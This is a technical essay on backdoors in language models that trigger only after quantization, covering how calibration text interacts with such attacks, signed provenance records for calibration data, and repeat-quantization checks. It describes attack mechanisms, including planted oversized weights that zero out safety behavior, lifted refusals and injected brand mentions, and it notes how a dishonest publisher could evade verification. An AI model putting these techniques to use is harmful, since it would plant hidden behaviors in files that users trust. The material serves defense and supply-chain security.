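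Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, found that whether a backdoor triggered by quantization survives a change of format depends on the format and the model, and that the number of bits alone does not predict it. Their altered English-to-Ukrainian translation models never swapped words for "friend" and "enemy" at 16 bits, but did so in up to 85% of cases after quantization. The test sentences were synthetic military messages, which may be easier to corrupt than real ones.

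*Widening the Gap* (Zhan, Egashira and colleagues, ICML 2026) describes the first quantization-triggered attack to work consistently on AWQ, GPTQ and llama.cpp's I-quants, all of which can use calibration text. These more elaborate methods had seemed safer until then. The attack plants very large weights in the model, which in many methods enlarge the rounding step so much that smaller weights in the same group become zero. An attacker can choose which weights are lost this way, and so remove the behavior that kept the model harmless before quantization.

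### Does the user's calibration text matter to these attacks?

The user's calibration text can't affect NF4, the 8-bit format or the K-quants that Egashira and colleagues attacked in 2025, because NF4 and the 8-bit format use no such text and the researchers made the K-quants without an importance matrix.

Adding an importance matrix would change the scales and might disturb the attack, but the evidence is mixed. The K-quant attack keeps only about 80% of the stored integers unchanged when the model's creator hides the behavior, so it can tolerate some disturbance. However, adding a little random noise to the weights before quantization restored the original level of code security in both models tested. The right amount of noise differed by a factor of ten between the two models, so it is hard to guess whether a matrix would have a similar effect.

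Liu and Yan's attack succeeded 87% of the time after AWQ and never after GPTQ. They attribute the difference to how predictable the stored values are. Once AWQ's channel factors are fixed, each stored value depends only on its own weight, while GPTQ's error compensation makes it depend on neighboring weights too, and the hidden behavior gets lost. The version of the model that was openly harmful at full precision stayed harmful after GPTQ, so GPTQ had not removed the behavior itself.

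Calibration text determines how GPTQ distributes the errors, but Liu and Yan attribute the protection to the fact that GPTQ distributes them at all, which it does with any text. They give one result for each method and did not vary the text, so some texts might let more of the attack through. In any case, GPTQ isn't a dependable defense. In the 2025 experiments, an altered Qwen2.5 1.5B wrote secure code 96.0% of the time at full precision and 42.6% after GPTQ, although the McDonald's behavior almost vanished, at 1.1%.

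GPTQ's objective should help the user here, because the altered model behaves well at full precision and GPTQ is designed to reproduce its outputs on the calibration text. Calibrating on text that resembles the situations where the hidden behavior would appear, such as coding questions or tool calls, might therefore prevent that behavior better than calibrating on Wikipedia articles. None of these experiments tests this.

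The attack in *Widening the Gap* probably depends least on the calibration text. An oversized weight enlarges the step for its group whatever text the user chooses. GPTQ could keep a neighboring weight from rounding to zero only by pushing it past half of the enlarged step, which would take more than a small adjustment. With AWQ, the text affects the channel factors and may affect clipping, which could shrink the step again, but the attack works on AWQ too.

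Harmless text can help repair an altered model if the software uses it differently. Seo, Park and Park (2026), in *ReQOR*, run ordinary text through the quantized model and compare each layer's output with what the full-precision layer would give for the same input. They use the differences to build a small correction that runs alongside the quantized layer. The method requires no examples of the harmful behavior.

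On a Qwen2.5 3B model altered with the 2024 attack, 82% of jailbreak attempts succeeded after quantization and none after ReQOR's repair. An existing method that also corrects quantization errors using calibration text, but aims only to preserve general ability, left the rate at 42.7%. ReQOR also remained effective against oversized weights, where other defenses largely failed. The compact version of the correction adds about 3.2% to the model's memory use. Building it requires the full-precision weights, so people who download only the quantized file can't build it themselves.

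### An experiment on text alone

None of the work described here shows that choosing the calibration text can produce a targeted behavior when the program is unmodified and the model is genuine. The nearest evidence is the comparison of three texts on Qwen2.5, where the results differed by about as much as chance would produce. Nobody chose those texts to cause a targeted behavior, so the comparison could not have shown whether a skilled attack would work. An experiment designed to test this could settle the question.

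The experimenter would fix the model, the program's version and settings, and the number, length and format of the samples. They would name the target beforehand, such as compliance with a set of harmful requests or the share of answers that favor one company. They would then quantize the model using different calibration sets: ordinary text, text about the target, text that deliberately avoids it, and text found by searching for the largest effect. The last set is essential because, without it, a negative result would show only that the obvious choices of text don't bias the outputs.

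Each kind of text would need at least ten separate samples, as in Williams and Aletras's study. The final measurements would have to use prompts that were not used in the search. With 400 prompts, a compliance rate near 40% has a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points, so detecting a shift of two or three points would take several thousand prompts.

The experiment should include GPTQ, AWQ and llama.cpp's importance matrix, at 4 bits and below, with plain rounding for comparison. It should also test general ability, because a text that causes the target behavior but ruins everything else would be easy to spot. If the searched texts did no better on new prompts than the best ordinary sample, choosing the text would give an attacker nothing beyond the option of trying many files. If they did clearly better, the calibration text would count as a means of attack in its own right.

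This would take little compute. Quantizing a model with 8 billion weights would take roughly ten minutes on one GPU, scaling down from the time Frantar and colleagues needed for OPT-175B. Three hundred quantized versions would take two or three days, not counting the tests.

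## What a calibration record must contain and how it is signed

A useful record identifies everything that can change the rounding, including the calibration text, the program and the weights, because any of these can be tampered with. It also identifies the output file. The publisher then signs the record.

### What to identify

| Item | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Digest of the calibration text | The publisher can rewrite the file under the same name, and nobody can tell which version guided the rounding |
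| Dataset revision, and row numbers or the random seed | Readers can't find out where the text came from or assemble it themselves |
| Tokenizer and chat template | The same sentences turn into different tokens, which produce different activations |
| Chunk or sample length | The model sees each passage with more or less context than it had originally |
| Order of the rows | A tool that takes the first 128 rows takes different ones |
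| Tool version and every option | Somebody repeating the work uses different rounding rules, or misses that the publisher ran altered code |
| Digest of the full-precision weights | Nobody can tell whether a fault came from the original model or from the quantization |
| Digest of the importance matrix | If a repeat gives a different model, nobody can tell whether the measuring or the rounding differed |
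| Digest of the quantized file | Anyone can attach the record to a different model |

A digest identifies the calibration text but doesn't show whether it was, for example, Polish prose or Python code. The dataset's revision and row numbers show where the text came from, and a reader can use the digest to confirm that they have assembled it correctly. A seed can replace the row numbers only if the record also identifies the sampling code.

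Programs can also split the same text into different tokens for the same model. ggml warns that llama.cpp's tokenizer may be less accurate than the model's original one, so a GPTQ tool and llama-imatrix could run the model on different tokens from the same text file. A GGUF file contains the vocabulary and can contain the chat template, so a digest of the full-precision GGUF file covers both. For GPTQ and AWQ, the publisher has to identify the tokenizer files separately.

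A GPTQ or AWQ publisher could also compute a single digest of the final token IDs, in the order the model received them. Changing the rows, their order, the template, the tokenizer or the sample length would change the digest, so it is a good test of whether someone has rebuilt the input exactly. It can't replace the separate items, because a mismatch wouldn't show which of them was wrong.

The order of the calibration text matters for llama.cpp because one extra token at the start of the file moves every chunk boundary. A digest of the finished file identifies the order as well as the content.

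A release number such as b10419 identifies llama.cpp's source code, but not the program the publisher ran. That program could include private changes, like aney's modified llama-imatrix, or malicious ones, like the rounding attacks. If the publisher used an official download, a digest of the program file lets anyone check it against that download. If the publisher compiled the program, the digest also depends on the compiler and its settings.

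### An example record

The software industry already has formats for such records. The in-toto framework is for signed statements about software, and SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a specification for protecting the steps that produce it. The in-toto *Statement layer specification* defines the outer part of a record, which names the files it applies to, and SLSA defines the provenance that goes inside. The current SLSA version is 1.2, but the type identifier for build provenance still ends in v1, according to VirtusLab's *Build Provenance and Attestations*.

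The following example describes one run of llama-quantize. The publisher, files and values are invented, and the digests are shortened. In a real record, the two type identifiers, the build type and the builder's id would be full https URLs.

```json
{
  "_type": "in-toto.io/Statement/v1",
  "subject": [{
    "name": "Example-8B-Q4_K_M.gguf",
    "digest": { "sha256": "c41d07..." }
  }],
  "predicateType": "slsa.dev/provenance/v1",
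  "predicate": {
    "buildDefinition": {
      "buildType": "example.org/gguf-quantize/v1",
      "externalParameters": {
        "format": "Q4_K_M",
        "options": "--imatrix imatrix.gguf",
        "calibration": "calibration.txt"
      },
      "resolvedDependencies": [
        {
          "name": "calibration.txt",
          "digest": { "sha256": "7a90e2..." },
          "annotations": {
            "dataset": "example/wiki-sample",
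            "revision": "4be1c8...",
            "rows": "0-4095, in order"
          }
        },
        {
          "name": "imatrix.gguf",
          "digest": { "sha256": "e5527b..." },
          "annotations": {
            "options": "-f calibration.txt -c 512 --parse-special",
            "program_sha256": "91ac3d..."
          }
        },
        {
          "name": "Example-8B-BF16.gguf",
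          "digest": { "sha256": "08f6b1..." }
        },
        {
          "name": "original-weights",
          "uri": "pkg:huggingface/example/Example-8B@1f0c92...",
          "digest": { "sha256": "d27e45..." }
        },
        {
          "name": "llama.cpp",
          "uri": "pkg:github/ggml-org/llama.cpp@b10419",
          "digest": { "gitCommit": "3c9a70..." }
        },
        {
          "name": "llama-quantize",
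          "digest": { "sha256": "b6640f..." }
        }
      ]
    },
    "runDetails": {
      "builder": { "id": "example.org/ana/workstation" },
      "metadata": { "startedOn": "2026-12-01T09:00:00Z" }
    }
  }
}
```

The `subject` is the finished file, `externalParameters` holds the publisher's choices, and `resolvedDependencies` lists the inputs with their digests. The `annotations` can hold anything, so this record uses them for the dataset rows and the llama-imatrix settings. The original weights and the converted BF16 file have separate entries because the conversion is another step that could go wrong. If the original weights span several files, the publisher can list each one or compute a single digest from all the files' digests.

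The calibration text belongs on the list even though llama-quantize never opens it, because SLSA recommends including anything that could affect the build if somebody tampered with it. A stricter arrangement would use two records, one with the matrix as its subject and the text as an input, and another with the GGUF file as its subject and the matrix as an input. The matrix's digest links the two, so a publisher who makes a dozen formats from one matrix has to describe the text only once.

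A publisher could follow SLSA and still fail to identify the calibration text. Build Level 3, the strictest build level, requires the external parameters to be complete, so the name calibration.txt would have to appear. But the digest goes in the list of dependencies, for which SLSA requires only "best effort". SLSA lets whoever creates a build type define it, so publishers could agree on one for quantization that requires an entry with a digest for every calibration text.

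The build type should also require publishers to state when they used no calibration text. SLSA treats a missing field and an empty one as the same, so a reader can't tell from an empty entry whether the publisher used no text or forgot to record it. A parameter with the value "none" makes it explicit that no text was used.

SLSA advises verifiers to reject any external parameter they don't recognize. A verifier who follows this advice would notice an `--override-kv` option, which can put a false dataset name into the GGUF metadata, provided the publisher or build system listed the options truthfully.

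### Signing and checking it

The publisher should finish every change to the GGUF file before computing its digest. in-toto matches a record to a file purely by digest, so the match survives renaming the file, but deleting a private path from the metadata afterwards breaks it even though the weights are the same. The gguf-hash tool in llama.cpp computes a digest of the weights alone, which a publisher could add as an annotation for readers who receive an edited copy.

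The signing itself takes three steps:

1. The software puts the in-toto statement into an envelope, usually in a simple format named DSSE.
2. It signs the envelope's contents with the publisher's private key.
3. It saves the envelope together with the certificate or other material needed to check the signature, in a separate file next to the model.

A long-lived private key can leak, and whoever gets it can sign malicious files in the publisher's name. Sigstore, a free signing service, reduces this risk by issuing certificates that expire quickly. The publisher logs in with an existing account, such as an email address, and the certificate ties the signature to that account. This also suits publishers who go by a pseudonym, because users can check that the same account signed last month's models without learning who the publisher is.

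A user who downloads the model checks that they trust the signer's identity, that the signature is valid, and that the file's digest matches the one in the record's subject. They can then compare the listed inputs with what they expected. In-toto treats two sets of digests as matching if any one digest matches, so if a record lists both SHA-256 and a broken hash function such as MD5, the user's software should accept only a SHA-256 match.

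A valid signature shows who made the claims and that nobody has changed them since, but not that they are true. A publisher could calibrate on a text chosen to weaken refusals, enter the digest of a Wikipedia file, and sign the result, and every check above would succeed. In *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), the industry group Coalition for Secure AI recommends a "claimant model", in which users decide whose claims to believe and withdraw that trust if a claim turns out to be false. Under this model, a signature is useful because the publisher can't easily disown a false claim once somebody has exposed it. Exposing it requires other evidence, such as the result of repeating the quantization.

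How far readers can trust the record depends on who fills it in. If Ana writes it on her own workstation, readers must rely entirely on her. If a hosted service runs the job and signs the record, Ana would have to deceive the service as well. The service can reliably report which code it ran, but Ana's script may still supply the digests of the text and the matrix. Under SLSA, services should therefore document which fields they take from the user's process without verifying them.

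The Coalition for Secure AI recommends signing a model as close as possible to the moment of creation, because somebody inside an organization could alter it before release. The group also asks for a new signature whenever anyone quantizes a model. The original developer's signature covers only the original files, not a community publisher's 4-bit version.

### Other places to keep the record

Several existing formats could hold information about calibration text. None of them has a field made for it.

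| Format | Where calibration text could go | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| GGUF metadata | an entry added by llama-quantize or a community | unsigned, and can't contain the digest of its own file |
| CycloneDX | the model card's datasets, or a workflow's inputs | defines the model card's datasets as those for training and evaluation |
| SPDX 3 | a dataset entry linked to the build as an input | has link types for training and testing data, but not for calibration data |
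| OpenSSF Model Signing | a file in the signed folder | doesn't show what the file was for |
| SLSA provenance | `resolvedDependencies` | doesn't require a complete list |

Putting the text's digest in the GGUF metadata keeps it with the model. When people copy only the GGUF file to another computer, they lose any separate files, but they could use the digest to find the full record.

CycloneDX and SPDX are formats for bills of materials, which list a product's components. In CycloneDX, a machine-learning component can have a model card that lists datasets. Putting the calibration text there would mislead readers in the same way as GGUF's general.datasets entry. The calibration text fits better in CycloneDX's formulation section, which describes the workflows used to make a product, including their inputs and outputs.

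The dataset profile in SPDX 3.0 describes a dataset's size, how people collected and preprocessed it, its known biases, and whether it contains sensitive personal information. This would tell a reader much more than a SLSA record does. SPDX has links for recording that a model was trained or tested on a dataset, but none for calibration. A publisher can describe the quantization as a build and list the dataset as an input, though software that looks only for training data would miss it.

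*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a signed list with a cryptographic hash for every file in a folder, which can include datasets. NVIDIA has signed every model in its NGC catalog this way since March 2025. If legraphista signed the K2 repository with OMS, the signature would cover the calibration text along with the models, with no extra work. It wouldn't show which of the models were quantized using that text.

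The developers of OMS haven't settled how much else the signature should contain. Maruseac and colleagues want to add information such as training data sources and the hardware used. In *OMS model signature and other attestations*, the contributor ralphbean argues against this and proposes keeping provenance and bills of materials in separately signed statements. People may add security scans and audits for years after a release, and if the model's signature covered the file that collects those statements, every addition would invalidate the signature.

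Separate statements are easier to lose, however. A website that copied a model could drop the calibration record, and the model's own signature would still be valid. ralphbean recommends that users require the statements they care about. A company could, for example, refuse any GGUF file without signed provenance from a publisher on its approved list.

SLSA provenance is the best place for the main record of calibration text, because it already separates inputs, settings and outputs. A GGUF entry or a bill of materials can repeat the text's digest, but repeating the whole description in several places would make contradictions more likely.

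### Text that the publisher can't release

For a gated dataset, the row numbers and a digest are enough. For private or personal text, publishing only a digest is less private than it seems.

A digest hides a text only from people who can't guess it. Suppose a clinic calibrates on 1 MB of letters, and a former employee has a copy of everything except one patient's date of birth. A laptop that hashes a gigabyte per second needs about 37 seconds to try all 36,525 dates in a century, and a match almost certainly identifies the right one. Someone who has the rest of the calibration text can use the same method to confirm that a company used a particular leaked document. Publishing a separate digest for each sample makes guessing easier, because the guesser needs to know only the rest of that sample.

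A plain hash lets anyone who has the public WikiText file confirm that the publisher used it, but it also lets a former employee confirm a guess about private text. For private text, the publisher can use a salted commitment. They generate 32 random bytes, called the salt, hash the salt followed by the text, and publish the result while keeping the salt secret. The former employee would then also have to guess the salt, which has 2²⁵⁶ possible values. The publisher is still bound to one text, because finding another that gives the same hash is infeasible.

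The publisher should label this value as a salted hash in the record, because software would compare a value labeled sha256 with the text's ordinary digest. SLSA's digest field allows labels other than sha256. The publisher needs a new salt for every text and must store each salt safely, because nobody can check the commitment without it. Salting also prevents outsiders from telling whether two publishers used the same text.

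Releasing the importance matrix can undo this protection. llama.cpp's current format stores sums over all the tokens, so the former employee could run the known chunks once, then rerun only the chunk with the missing date for each guess. That comes to 36,525 chunks of 512 tokens, or about an hour on a GPU that processes 5,000 tokens a second. Small numerical differences between computers might make a correct guess harder to recognize, but a clinic shouldn't rely on that. If the text is sensitive, publishing only the matrix's digest is safer. The quantized weights also depend on the text, though they reveal much less about it.

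If the publisher gives an auditor the text and the salt in confidence, the auditor can recompute the commitment, which the public can't do. After reading the text, the auditor can sign a separate statement about the same GGUF file, for example that the text is ordinary customer correspondence in three languages and contains no harmful instructions. Readers then rely on the auditor's identity as well as the publisher's. A matching commitment shows that the auditor read the text in the record, but not that the publisher calibrated on it.

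### IBM's pipeline for Granite

IBM converts and quantizes its Granite models in public. Its *gguf* code repository contains automated workflows that convert a model to GGUF, quantize it, test it, and upload the results to Hugging Face. Each workflow lists the source models, the target formats, and the versions of llama.cpp and of Transformers, the library used in the conversion. For Granite 4.2 8B, IBM lists Transformers 5.8.0 and llama.cpp b9850 as known to work.

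The uploads can also identify the job that produced them. For instance, IBM's upload message for a set of Granite 3.2 files contains the run number 13547408014 and the path of the workflow file at the tag v3.2-rc.2. A reader can look up that file to see which settings the job used, which is more than most community publishers offer.

Compared with the example record, several things are missing:

- The sample configuration identifies the source models by name, without a revision or digest.
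- The upload message gives a Git tag, which a maintainer can later move to different code. SLSA's own example pairs such a name with the exact commit.
- The workflow switches from bf16 to f16 if the first conversion fails, so the settings alone don't show which full-precision file it quantized.
- Maintainers can compile llama.cpp on their own computers and add the programs to the repository, so the release number doesn't fully identify them.
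- The run number and workflow path are optional text in an unsigned message, so anyone with permission to upload could enter other values.

The pipeline doesn't appear to use calibration text, so this is probably not among the gaps. IBM's instructions list four llama.cpp programs to build, and llama-imatrix isn't one of them. The supported formats also don't include the I-quants, which usually need an importance matrix. But readers have to infer this, because the workflow settings have no entry that rules out calibration text.

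An explicit entry would be useful because other publishers quantize the same models differently. bartowski's *granite 4.2 8b GGUF* offers versions made with an importance matrix and llama.cpp b10603. IBM's pipeline and bartowski both produce the Q4_K_M format, so a user can't tell from the model's name and format that bartowski's version depends on a calibration text and IBM's probably doesn't.

IBM also signs Granite models, and calls the feature experimental. IBM's *Signature verification* tells users to make sure they haven't added, removed or changed any files in their copy of the model, then check the signature against the identity Granite.Preview@ibm.com. That suits someone who downloads a whole repository, but GGUF users often want one file out of a dozen. The instructions don't mention GGUF files, and the release steps in the *gguf* repository don't include signing.

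IBM could close most of these gaps without changing how it quantizes. Its jobs already run on GitHub, and SLSA's documentation cites GitHub as an example of a service that can sign provenance for its own builds. IBM would need to add the digests of the source weights, the converted file, the program and each output, and a parameter recording the calibration text as "none".

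## Checking a record by repeating the quantization

A signed record can still be false, and the most direct way to test one is to quantize the model again from the inputs it lists and compare the result with the published file. One tester can do this for everyone who downloads the file by signing a separate statement about the same digest.

For a model made with an importance matrix, the work divides into two checks:

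- The *matrix check* runs the calibration text through the full-precision model and compares the new importance matrix with the publisher's.
- The *file check* gives the publisher's matrix to llama-quantize and compares the new weights with the published ones.

A tester needs both the file check and the matrix check, because a made-up matrix would pass the first and a file from an altered rounding program would pass the second.

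### The file check

llama-quantize never runs the model. According to llama.cpp's *llama-quant.cpp*, it takes one weight array at a time, hands small groups of rows to the processor's threads, and puts each group's result in its own place in the output. With 4,096 columns, a group is four rows. In ggml's K-quant code, which does the rounding, the result for a row depends only on that row's weights and the importance values, and nothing is random. So the number of threads, and which thread finishes first, shouldn't matter.

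The same program with the same inputs should therefore reproduce every weight exactly. This conclusion comes from the source code. A trial on several computers would be better evidence, but nobody seems to have published one.

A different build of the same source code may not produce a matching file. Many processors can compute *a* × *b* + *c* with one rounding instead of two, and compilers differ in when they use this shortcut, so the last digit of a result can change. The tester needs the publisher's program file, or the same compiler and settings.

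The digest of the whole file often won't match even when every weight does, because the metadata includes the path of the publisher's importance matrix unless the publisher deleted that entry, as point.free recommends.

A tester can solve this by comparing digests of the weights alone, using the gguf-hash tool. According to llama.cpp's *llama-gguf-hash*, the tool also computes a digest for each array and can check a model against a saved list, so the tester can see which arrays differ. Its default hash is a fast checksum for developers that a determined attacker could probably defeat, so publishers should select SHA-256.

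### The matrix check

Recomputing the importance matrix is harder because it requires running the model, usually on a GPU. Computers round the result of every floating-point addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. With three significant digits, 1.00 + 0.004 gives 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still gives 1.00. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, for a total of 1.01. A GPU adds thousands of products in parallel, in an order that depends on the hardware, the software and the shape of the data.

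These differences are usually repeatable. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) ran language models repeatedly in two common programs, vLLM and Transformers, without special settings. The results were identical to the last bit as long as the GPU model, the software versions, the number format, the batch size and the number of GPUs sharing each layer stayed the same. Two GPUs of the same model, rented from different companies, also gave identical results.

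Identical runs differed only because some code for integer-quantized models lets parallel threads add to the same total in whatever order they finish. The differences appeared when a GPTQ version of Qwen3 8B ran with one of vLLM's two routines for such models, and disappeared with the other.

Major updates to NVIDIA's libraries shifted the model's internal activations by 1% to 5%. Batch size, the number of texts the GPU processes together, affected the results for texts shorter than about 4,000 tokens, which includes nearly all calibration samples. The content of the other texts in the batch never had an effect.

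Variation in batch size is also the main reason online services give different answers to the same question, according to a post by the company Thinking Machines Lab that the software developer Willison quotes. The number of texts in a batch depends on how many people are using the service. A publisher who runs a calibration job alone has a fixed batch size and only needs to record it.

llama-imatrix seems well suited to repetition. llama.cpp copies the activations from the GPU and adds up their squares one row at a time, and a lock prevents two threads from adding at once. Any variation should therefore come from the activations. But the batch size affects those too. With a batch of 2,048 tokens and chunks of 512, the program runs four chunks together, and the matrix file records the chunk length but not the batch size or the GPU. The program's version matters as well, because commit notes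 for llama.cpp list changes to its arithmetic and batching.

For an exact matrix check, a record therefore needs the GPU model, the driver and library versions, and the batch size, in addition to the items in the previous section. Cankaya did not test llama.cpp, whose own GPU code could behave differently.

### How close two matrices should be

A tester with a different GPU has to accept some difference, but averaging over the whole text should keep it very small. If every activation were off by a random 2%, its square would be off by about 4%. Over the 298,496 tokens in bartowski's calibration text, these errors would mostly cancel, leaving each column's average squared activation off by about 0.01%. Errors that lean in one direction wouldn't cancel, so the real figure could be higher.

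A different text should produce a much larger difference. If the activations in a column follow a bell curve, two random samples of that length from the same source would have averages about 0.4% apart by chance. The gap would be wider in practice because neighboring tokens resemble each other. With thousands of columns to compare, a tester could easily tell 0.01% from 0.4%. Both figures are estimates that someone would need to measure before relying on a threshold.

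Cosine similarity, a common way to compare two lists of numbers, can hide differences between importance matrices because large values have most of the influence on the result. If two columns have importance 100 and 1 in the publisher's matrix and 100 and 3 in the tester's, the similarity is 0.9998, although the second column's importance differs by a factor of three. Comparing each column as a ratio would reveal this. llama-imatrix can compute cosine similarity, but only between neighboring blocks in the same matrix.

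A publisher could still hide a small substitution. Replacing one of bartowski's 583 chunks with other ordinary text would shift a typical column by less than 0.02%. That is about the size of the noise, so a tolerance that allows for the noise would probably allow the substitution too. The publisher would gain little from it, because the text affects the file only through the matrix. In a mixture-of-experts model, however, a single chunk may supply all the tokens that reach a rarely used expert, so the tester should compare each expert separately.

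### Why GPTQ and AWQ are harder

GPTQ has no equivalent of the importance matrix that a publisher could measure once and release. Each block's inputs come from the blocks already rounded, so a small early difference can affect every later block.

In the earlier two-weight example, the stored pair changes only when *r*, the average product of the two inputs, crosses 0.25, so two computers that measure *r* as 0.900 and 0.901 produce the same pair. In general, noise changes the rounding only of weights close to a midpoint between two levels. A change of 0.001 in *r* moves the second weight by 0.0004 of a step. If weights are equally likely to lie anywhere between two midpoints, a shift of that size changes the rounding of about one in 2,500.

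However, one flip can cause others. Suppose earlier adjustments leave the first weight at 0.4999 on one computer and 0.5001 on another, with *r* at 0.9. The first computer rounds this weight down to 0 and raises the second weight from 0.4 to 0.85, which rounds to 1. The other computer rounds the first weight up to 1 and lowers the second to −0.05, which rounds to 0. The files hold (0, 1) and (1, 0), so neither integer matches, but the models behave much alike because both pairs give a small output error.

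Releasing GPTQ's matrix H for every layer would let testers repeat the rounding step by itself. But for Llama 3.1 8B, those matrices would take about 16 GB at 32 bits per value, more than three times the size of the 4-bit model.

Repeating an AWQ quantization is most likely to fail at the choice among 20 values of α, which controls how strongly AWQ scales each channel. If two values give almost the same error, noise can change which one is chosen, and that changes many of the layer's stored numbers at once. If the publisher releases the channel factors and clipping limits, a tester can repeat the rounding exactly and check separately that each α had an error close to the lowest.

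Evidence from repeat runs is limited but encouraging. In *SHq*, a paper on number formats for quantized weights, Helcig, Killian and Alistarh (2026) repeated a GPTQ run on the same type of GPU, and every weight matched. They also changed the GPU type or the batch size and compared the resulting models by KL divergence, which measures how far a quantized model's next-token probabilities are from the original model's. The divergence was 1.2% to 1.6% lower in most of these runs and 5.1% to 5.5% higher in one, though that increase may have been due to chance.

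Testers can reduce the noise. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), running models in 32-bit floating point usually gave the most consistent scores across different batch sizes and numbers of GPUs. Programmers can also write GPU routines whose results don't depend on the batch size. Cankaya cites a loss of speed of about 20% for one set of these routines, which is a nuisance for an online service but trivial for a calibration job that takes minutes.

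### What a dishonest publisher could hide

The weakest check is to accept a repeated quantization if its score is close to the original's. *REAL-Q* (2026), which introduces another calibrated method, quantized Qwen3 0.6B to 4 bits with five different random samples of WikiText-2. The KL divergence ranged from 0.0679 to 0.0692, a spread of about 2%. In the experiment by Helcig and colleagues, changing the GPU or batch size while keeping the text fixed shifted the divergence by at least as much. The models and methods differ, but a tolerance wide enough to allow for a change of GPU would probably also accept a file calibrated on a different text.

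Counting how many stored integers agree is a stricter check, but in a model with 8 billion weights, 99.9% agreement still leaves 8 million weights that the publisher could have set to anything. Rounding attacks on small models have worked by overriding a few percent of the rounding choices, and nobody has shown how few overrides an attack on a language model would need.

The tester can do better by checking which integers differ. Noise alone moves a weight only to a neighboring level, and only if the weight was already near the midpoint between the two. In llama.cpp's files, noise can also change many of a group's integers at once, because it can change which scale is chosen when two candidates have nearly equal errors. The tester can check for this by recomputing both errors. Differences that fit neither pattern are suspicious.

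For GPTQ, this test works only if the tester stops early differences from spreading, and the published file makes that possible:

1. The tester runs the calibration text through the publisher's own quantized blocks, so that each block starts from the same weights.
2. Within a layer, the tester adjusts and rounds one column at a time, as GPTQ does.
3. If a weight lies within a small margin of a midpoint, the tester accepts either neighboring integer, takes the one in the published file, and passes on the error that it causes.
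4. If the published integer is wrong by more than the margin, the file fails.

Cankaya used a similar method to compare generated text, giving both runs the same tokens so that one early difference didn't change everything after it. Applying the method to GPTQ would require a modified program.

Under this rule, the publisher can freely choose values only for weights that were nearly undecided anyway. At a rate of one in 2,500, a row of 4,096 has one or two such weights, and changing one moves it by a full step. If the inputs are similar in size, ordinary rounding errors in the row add up to about 18 steps, so the publisher's choices would amount to less than a tenth of the quantization noise. An input that becomes very large on a trigger phrase would give the publisher more influence, so the margin should be as small as the hardware allows. A publisher might also claim to have used a rare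 GPU, hoping that testers will excuse a poor match.

Cankaya removes the tolerance with a program that runs on an ordinary processor and imitates the rounding of four NVIDIA GPU models. It reproduced a full pass through Qwen3 4B bit for bit. If somebody extended it to calibration, a tester could check a claim about a run on an A100 without owning one, though imitating a GPU for 262,144 tokens would probably be slow.

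### When nobody can repeat the run

A tester can't repeat the measurement if the calibration text is private. Three other checks remain possible, and they catch different problems:

| Check | False claim about the text | Altered quantizing program | Harmful behavior planted in the original weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact repetition | yes | yes | no |
| Trusted hardware | yes | yes, if readers know the genuine program's digest | no |
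| Zero-knowledge proof | yes | yes | no |
| Behavioral comparison | no | only if the test prompts bring out the change | only if the test prompts bring out the behavior |

The last column follows from how quantization-conditioned attacks work. An untampered program produces the harmful file from the prepared weights, so repeating the job faithfully reproduces the attack.

**Trusted hardware** means processors and GPUs that can run a program in a protected area that the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read or change. The chip hashes the program and signs a report with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. A quantizing program running there could compute the digests of the text, the weights and the output itself, so the publisher couldn't enter a false one. The text would stay private, and no one would need a tolerance. But readers would have to trust the manufacturer, and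 the protection is weakest against someone with physical access. In 2025, researchers extracted signing keys from such systems by attaching equipment to the computer's memory. A rented server is therefore better for this than the publisher's own workstation.

**A zero-knowledge proof** lets the publisher prove that a computation on a private input gave a certain result without revealing the input. It requires no special hardware, but, as Cankaya notes, the computation must give the same result every time. Producing the proof also takes far more computation than the original calculation. The 2024 system zkLLM, by Sun, Li and Zhang, needed up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion weights. At that rate, 128 calibration samples would take up to 32 hours, not counting any proof of the rounding. Newer systems are probably faster. For llama.cpp, the proof would need to cover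 only the computation of the importance matrix from the calibration text, because anyone with the matrix can repeat the rest.

Behavioral comparison means giving the same prompts to the quantized and full-precision models. It works for any file, requires nothing from the publisher except the name of the original model, and measures what users care about. llama.cpp's *README.md* lists perplexity and KL divergence as the usual measures of quantization loss, but these averages can hide changes in refusals, so the prompts should include both harmful and harmless requests as well as the user's own tasks.

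The number of prompts limits what a tester can find. If a file misbehaves on one ordinary request in 1,000, a test of 3,000 random requests has about a 95% chance of including at least one such request. If it misbehaves only after a secret phrase, random requests will almost never reveal the problem.

Comparison is the only one of these checks that can expose an attack planted in the original weights. In the earlier McDonald's experiment, the altered Llama model mentioned the company in most answers, but only after quantization, so a few dozen open-ended questions would have exposed the attack. But comparison can't show which text guided the rounding, because many texts produce files that behave almost identically.
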